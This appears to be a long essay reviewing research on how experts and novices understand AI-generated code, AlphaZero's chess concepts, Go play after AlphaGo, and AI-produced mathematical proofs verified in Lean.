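The clearest sign that people read AI-generated code as if it does what it was meant to do comes from beginners. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 students who had taken one introductory programming course. In each of five tasks, the students read a description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs, then read an AI model's attempt at the function and predicted that code's output. Half of the AI's attempts were faulty, and the researchers had warned the students that the code might contain bugs.

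In one task, a function was supposed to reverse the letters of each word and then sort the words, so "cat" and "bed" should have become "deb" and "tac". A faulty version reversed the letters again after sorting, so it returned "bed" and "cat". A reader who trusts the name `reverseWords` and the first two steps will miss the third and give the intended answer.

The students got all three predictions right for 59 per cent of the descriptions but only 32.5 per cent of the functions. Twenty-nine of the 32 students gave the intended output at least once for a function that actually produced something else. Only three said afterwards that they had made a mistake by assuming the code worked.

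Zi and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine produces. But some of the students may have repeated the intended answer as a reasonable guess because they couldn't work out what the code did. Eighteen reported Python features they didn't know, such as `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word. An experienced Python programmer wouldn't have this problem, because most of the code that puzzled the students was ordinary, compact Python. Experts might have a larger advantage on AI code like this than on code in the plainer style taught to beginners.

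The experiment included no experts, so it can't show whether experts would have made fewer of these errors. It also measured comprehension by asking participants for outputs, while Oertel and colleagues asked people to find errors. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, reports that most studies comparing common measures of comprehension have found no correlation between them, so experts who do better on one task may not do better on the other.

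AI code sometimes contains the kind of cue that has misled experienced readers in other experiments. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) describes work by Fan and colleagues in which some code from Codex, an early OpenAI model, had names that suggested the wrong algorithm. Such names could act as false beacons, but Fan and colleagues did not measure how often reviewers believed them.

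### What reviewers expect AI to get wrong

Reviewers usually know or suspect that code came from an AI model, and this can change how they read it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 practitioners, who averaged seven years in the software industry, as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all four files before AI coding tools became widely available. In two of the files, labels falsely attributed certain passages to an AI tool, and each of these passages was labeled for some reviewers but not for others.

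Reviewers looked longer at the same passage when it had a label. On one complex 25-line passage, they spent about 15 seconds (60 per cent) longer. Their eyes moved in steps of about the same length, which Khojah and colleagues take to mean that the reviewers were no more thorough. The researchers had planted errors in the files but didn't score whether reviewers found them, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

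Other work suggests that knowing code is AI-generated can help programmers. Khojah and colleagues describe a study by Tang and colleagues in which programmers who knew that code came from GitHub Copilot searched more and looked back and forth more often between the code and its comments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), apparently discussing the same study, reports that these programmers also repaired the code better. The study used only short pieces of code.

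One developer in Khojah's experiment would assume that a person had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but said that the same code from an AI would just seem strange. That suspicion could lead a reviewer to investigate code like the odd averaging program, or to "correct" it and introduce a bug.

The reviewers disagreed about which errors to expect. Twelve of the 32 said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors than in human code but more problems with style and consistency. Those who trusted it less looked mainly for logical errors. One developer with two years' experience thought AI made a much wider range of mistakes than people do, and that many would pass the usual tests.

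More experienced reviewers don't seem to be warier of AI code than less experienced ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed automatic checks. For all eight types of change, reviewers who were less willing to accept AI changes than human ones outnumbered those who were more willing. The difference was largest for rewrites meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged, where 146 were less willing and 21 were more willing. This extra reluctance had almost no correlation with reviewing experience (.05, 95 per cent interval −.08 to .17). The survey may exaggerate the reluctance, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation. It also measured attitudes, and warier reviewers don't necessarily find more errors.

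### Where the errors in AI code are

Errors in AI code only partly match those in human code. In the same work, Fan and colleagues found that Codex made many of the mistakes people make, while Tambon and colleagues later identified ten bug patterns that differ from human ones.

In a large comparison, Improta and colleagues used an automatic tool to flag possible security weaknesses in the same number of human and AI functions. The results varied by language. In C, the most common warning for people and for all three AI models was about copying data without checking that it fits in the available space. The human code had the most of these warnings, at about 29,000. A reviewer who learned to check for this problem in human code would also have reason to check for it in AI code.

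The match was worse in Python. Human code most often drew warnings for failing to check for unusual conditions, about 13,200 compared with 1,500 for GPT-3.5's code. Code from GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder drew about 13,400 and 10,900 warnings for passing unsafe text to the operating system as a command, compared with 2,200 for human code. A reviewer guided by the human pattern might spend too little time on these commands. However, the figures count automatic warnings rather than confirmed errors, and the models are old.

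*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) compared mistakes that people had deliberately added to correct Python programs with errors from AI models' failed attempts at the same tasks. The errors of gpt-oss-20b tended to involve special cases and broken constraints, while those of a small Qwen model more often involved data types and misused library functions. When people edited a faulty AI draft, the remaining errors tended to be errors of logic. But the researchers had told people what sort of mistakes to add, so the human errors are weak evidence of what programmers get wrong by accident.

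None of these studies tested whether experienced reviewers can predict where the errors in AI code will be, which would be the most direct way to find out whether their expectations fit it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes written by coding agents led to later bugs about as often as human changes, or less often. But error counts aren't enough to answer the question, because reviewers could still miss more of the bugs in AI code if they were in places reviewers seldom check. The same study suggests that reviewers may learn the strengths and limits of AI contributions as a project matures, though it didn't test this.

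### Labels and rewriting

If experts can't recognise the plan behind a piece of code, telling them the plan might help. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (Neumüller, Raschke and Tichy, 2025) tested this with 56 students, academics and professional developers. Participants worked on four exercises in a Java system for a supermarket chain. In two, they answered questions about what the code did, and in the other two, they found and fixed an error. Half the participants saw a comment above each algorithm giving its name and a link to its Wikipedia article.

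The median score was 32.25 points out of 40.5 with the labels and 26.25 without them, an improvement of about 23 per cent (p = .040). The labels had no effect on the total time, perhaps because many people used all the time they had.

Neumüller and colleagues also divided the participants into three equal groups using a short programming test. The labels raised the average score by 4.1 points in the least experienced group, 8.3 in the middle group and 2.3 in the most experienced, which reduced the experts' lead. The middle group with labels scored higher than the most experienced group without them. Each average comes from only about nine people, and the researchers made the comparison after the experiment, so the exact pattern may not replicate.

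The most experienced participants probably gained least from the labels because they could already recognise standard algorithms such as quicksort. They might gain more from a label on an unusual program, where their knowledge would help less. That is a guess, because the experiment didn't use AI-generated code or compare conventional with unconventional code.

The two debugging exercises, a quicksort that wrongly left out an element and a binary search that was off by one, are also relevant to misread details. A label could have encouraged readers to assume that the code followed the standard algorithm. Some participants said they instead used the label as a checklist, comparing each step with what the algorithm should do. But they knew from failing tests that something was wrong. A reviewer without a failing test might read the label and not check the steps.

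A label also has to be accurate. If the AI model that wrote the code also writes the label, it may describe what the code was supposed to do rather than what it does. Fan and colleagues' finding about misleading names in Codex's code suggests that this could happen.

Rewriting unusual code in a conventional form might help experts more, since they could then use the plans they already know. *GazeCopilot* (2025) studied how well programmers understood messy code after GitHub Copilot had rewritten it. The experiment compared different prompts for the rewriting, including some based on the programmer's eye movements, but it didn't compare rewritten code with the original, so it can't show whether rewriting itself helps. A useful comparison would also have to check whether the rewriting had removed or added errors.

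### Language models as reviewers

Some teams use language models to check code, and these models may share experts' dependence on conventional forms. The experiment by Choi and colleagues hints at this, though it tested repair rather than review. Without test results, GPT-5.2 fixed 67.7 per cent of the programs in which people had inserted errors, but only 19.7 and 17.3 per cent of the programs that the two AI models had got wrong. When it was also given the failed tests, it fixed 67.7, 44.9 and 50.4 per cent. Two other models showed much the same pattern. But the difference may have nothing to do with convention, because people had inserted their errors by making one to four small changes to correct programs, while the AI programs were failed attempts that may have needed much more work. To test whether convention matters, researchers would need to give a model two programs that do the same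 thing and contain the same error, one conventional and one not.

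## What happens when AI work follows patterns no expert has learned?

Experts can learn at least some of the new patterns. Four of the world's best chess players found about a quarter of an AI program's unusual moves before studying examples and nearly half afterwards. Professional Go players began choosing better moves within a few years of losing to AI. In 2026, specialists needed about a month to explain the main new idea in one AI-generated proof. Nobody gave the same material to novices, so we can't tell from these cases how much of their advantage experts lose at first or later regain.

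### Finding chess concepts that people don't know

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts in its neural network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for the concepts that people don't share.

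When AlphaZero considers a position, its network converts the board into thousands of numbers, called activations, and a search explores possible sequences of moves. Schut and colleagues compared the sequence AlphaZero preferred with sequences it rejected. They assumed that the preferred one contained more of some concept, and they represented the concept as a list of weights, v, with one weight for each activation. To find the weights, they solved this problem:

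minimise ‖v‖<sub>1</sub>, subject to v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step t

Here z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> stands for the activations at step t of the preferred sequence, and z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for those of a rejected one. The expression v · z is the weighted sum of the activations, which serves as the concept's score. ‖v‖<sub>1</sub> is the total size of the weights, and keeping it small leaves most of them at 0. (A further condition has to exclude the trivial answer in which they are all 0.)

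Suppose there are only two activations, with values of (3, 1) and then (4, 2) in the preferred sequence, and (1, 1) and then (2, 5) in the rejected one. The weights (1, 0) give the preferred sequence scores of 3 and 4 and the rejected one scores of 1 and 2, so they pass. The weights (0, 1) give scores of 1 and 2 against 1 and 5, so they fail at the second step. Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality for a concept that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

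They searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

### Which concepts were teachable and new?

Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught, which removed 97.6 per cent of them. For each concept, they collected other positions that showed it and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of those positions. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped less.

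The researchers tested for novelty by feeding the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the AlphaZero directions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 initial concepts, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

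A concept could pass the novelty test even if people knew it but seldom used it. The test also relied on AlphaZero's own network, which may represent more detail in the kinds of position it trained on. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones and still be new in how it applies to particular positions.

In one of their examples, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which tempts Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. Strong players know this trick, but AlphaZero's analysis included a later queen sacrifice that works only if the black pawn has moved and otherwise leaves White in a losing position.

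### Four grandmasters before and after

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in puzzles covering three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The table doesn't name the players because the researchers kept their scores anonymous.

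| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 points |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 points |

Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, but the player's score rose by 9. The 6 may be left over from an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which reported that player's second score as 44 per cent, or 7 out of 16.

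The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small for such mixed results. Even if the changes varied as little as those counts allow, the standard error would be about 0.32. The average improvement would then be at most 2.7 standard errors rather than seven, which is still reasonable evidence that scores rose.

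The study is weaker evidence that the players learned these particular concepts, because it had no control group. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random, but with only 12 in each, one set could easily have been harder. They also concede that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted players to look for strange moves in general. They had addressed a similar problem with the student network by also training it on random positions. For the players, a second group of grandmasters could have served as a control by studying AlphaZero's moves from unrelated concepts.

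The scores may also understate what the players noticed. In the second test, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players fell back on strategies they knew better. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space while a pawn behind, then rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle on the same concept.

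AlphaZero's ideas recur, so a player can learn one from a few examples and use it in a position they have never seen. This kind of study would be pointless with scrambled boards, because memorising one random position might improve a player's memory technique but would teach them nothing about where the pieces will stand on the next board. The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time to study, and Schut and colleagues think more time might have helped.

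### Go players after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers many more players and a much longer period. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and by the end of 2017 other superhuman programs had followed. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game.

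Shin and colleagues used the program KataGo to estimate a player's chance of winning after the player's move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. They scored each move by subtracting the difference from 100. If KataGo's move would give a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move 52 per cent, the score is 97. Average scores changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017. The analysis allowed for differences between players, so the rise doesn't simply reflect stronger players entering the game.

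Players also left known sequences earlier. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that created a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records. Before superhuman AI, these new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points, because the new moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the programs' openings, but several results suggest that they did more. Their scores also rose for the 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice and for replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choices. Scores rose between moves 21 and 50 too, although 99 per cent of games had left all known sequences by move 21.

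These results rule out pure copying of whole sequences, but a player could still learn a small pattern from AI and use it in a new position, which is how chunks work. The results therefore fit the idea that professionals acquired new chunks. The professionals may also have learned new principles, and we can't distinguish the two from the game records.

The study has no control group either, because no comparable professionals were cut off from AI. But a sudden rise after 66 flat years is unlikely to be a coincidence. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), found that players seem to benefit from seeing an AI's reasoning, which a list of its moves doesn't show. The grandmasters in Schut's study saw AlphaZero's planned continuations as well as its moves.

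### Reading a proof "from the aliens"

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. One was a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns equations such as x − y = 3 in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. When the clock is large enough, finding values that satisfy just 1 per cent of the equations is NP-hard, even if some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

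The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the text messages she sent him on the evening of the release. She wrote that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", where a code is a way of representing information, not a computer program. She called the construction recursive, crazy and alien, but suspected that a proof might exist using a different code that she considered natural.

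Much of her difficulty came from the writing. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied despite known impossibility results, and many citations were irrelevant. She asked the AI model GPT-6 Astra what one component was supposed to achieve, and to answer, it had to combine claims from all over the paper. The programmers Letovsky and Soloway studied had similar trouble when the lines of code for one plan were scattered through the program.

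Moshkovitz's expertise did help on that first evening. She could tell that the code was neither of two codes that specialists already used, and she knew which results seemed to rule it out. A beginner would have found every part equally strange, including the parts familiar to specialists.

She then spent several weeks studying the proof almost full-time with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer, other colleagues and GPT-6 Astra. In early November, about a month after the release, she gave a three-hour lecture (Aaronson, 2026, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*). She explained the new code and how it avoids the limits of older ones, but did not reach the soundness analysis, which shows that the construction never makes an unsolvable problem look solvable.

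By then she was calling the construction "Hadamard with a noise test", after a code that specialists already knew. The construction had seemed alien, but now it was a variation on that code, like a new branch that a chess player adds to an opening. She had also given it a short name, so other specialists could start to treat it as one unit.

Experts recognised more in some AI proofs. A favourite trick of Roman Sauer's replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reported finding it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He was unfamiliar with its use on those problems.

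Experts also understood one later proof quickly. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used a Claude model to prove a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. Aaronson had known about the proof for several weeks. When he wrote about it a few days after the announcement, specialists already understood it, and four researchers had written what he called a "beautiful-looking exposition".

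These are a few people's accounts of proofs they cared about, so we can't judge from them how hard AI proofs usually are. We also can't tell how much of the difficulty came from unfamiliar ideas and how much from poor writing. Researchers could separate the two by giving some specialists the original proof and others a clear rewrite of the same argument, then comparing how long each group takes to explain it.

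### Knowing that a proof is correct without understanding it

Mathematicians can be sure of a proof that none of them understands if they check it in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The author writes every definition and step in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the theorem is true as stated in Lean.

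Such a check can confirm that a result is true without showing a person why. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Lean can check this by confirming that n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)² and applying the step repeatedly. But a person may not see why the sum is always a square until someone draws a square of dots and shows that each new odd number adds an L-shaped border, making the next larger square.

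On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had made it with Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the groups behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. They confirmed that the formal statement matched the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved that statement, and that it didn't exploit a bug in the kernel. They could do all of this without following the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

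The first of those checks still needs expert judgement, because Lean can verify a proof even if someone has written down the wrong statement. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent of the results had complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. An expert can check this without reading the proof, because only the statement and the definitions it uses matter. Someone who expects the usual definition could still overlook a small change in it, though no study seems to have tested this.

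De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, so the Lean code alone doesn't qualify. Their view reasonably describes what mathematicians want from a proof, but it doesn't make the theorem any less certain.

A formal proof can also show experts that they were wrong before they understand why. Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge used AI to find a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Mathematicians are confident in the result because it has been formally proved, but the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid says the effort to digest it has "just begun".

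### Making an AI proof easier to learn

Stan Letovsky, who studied delocalised plans in the 1980s, thinks missing definitions are part of the difficulty. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), he suggests measuring a proof's comprehensibility by its length when the reader already knows a shared library of concepts. If a proof repeats the same 40-line argument ten times, the repetitions take up 400 lines. Defining the argument once and adding ten one-line references to it takes 50 lines, and only the ten references are new to readers who already know the argument. A chess master makes a similar saving by remembering five chunks instead of 25 pieces.

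If an AI model never introduces the definition, readers have to discover the repetition themselves. Letovsky offers this as an untested suggestion drawn from software, and says he is not a mathematician. A very short proof can also be hard to follow, so length can't fully explain the difficulty.

The length of the Riemann proof is a poor guide to how alien it is. Alpöge first said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this was a joke, that the true figure was about 60,000, and that he had padded the proof on purpose. He bet that most of it was unnecessary. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so specialists should recognise many of its parts. Aaronson still expects it to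 take years to distil the ideas.
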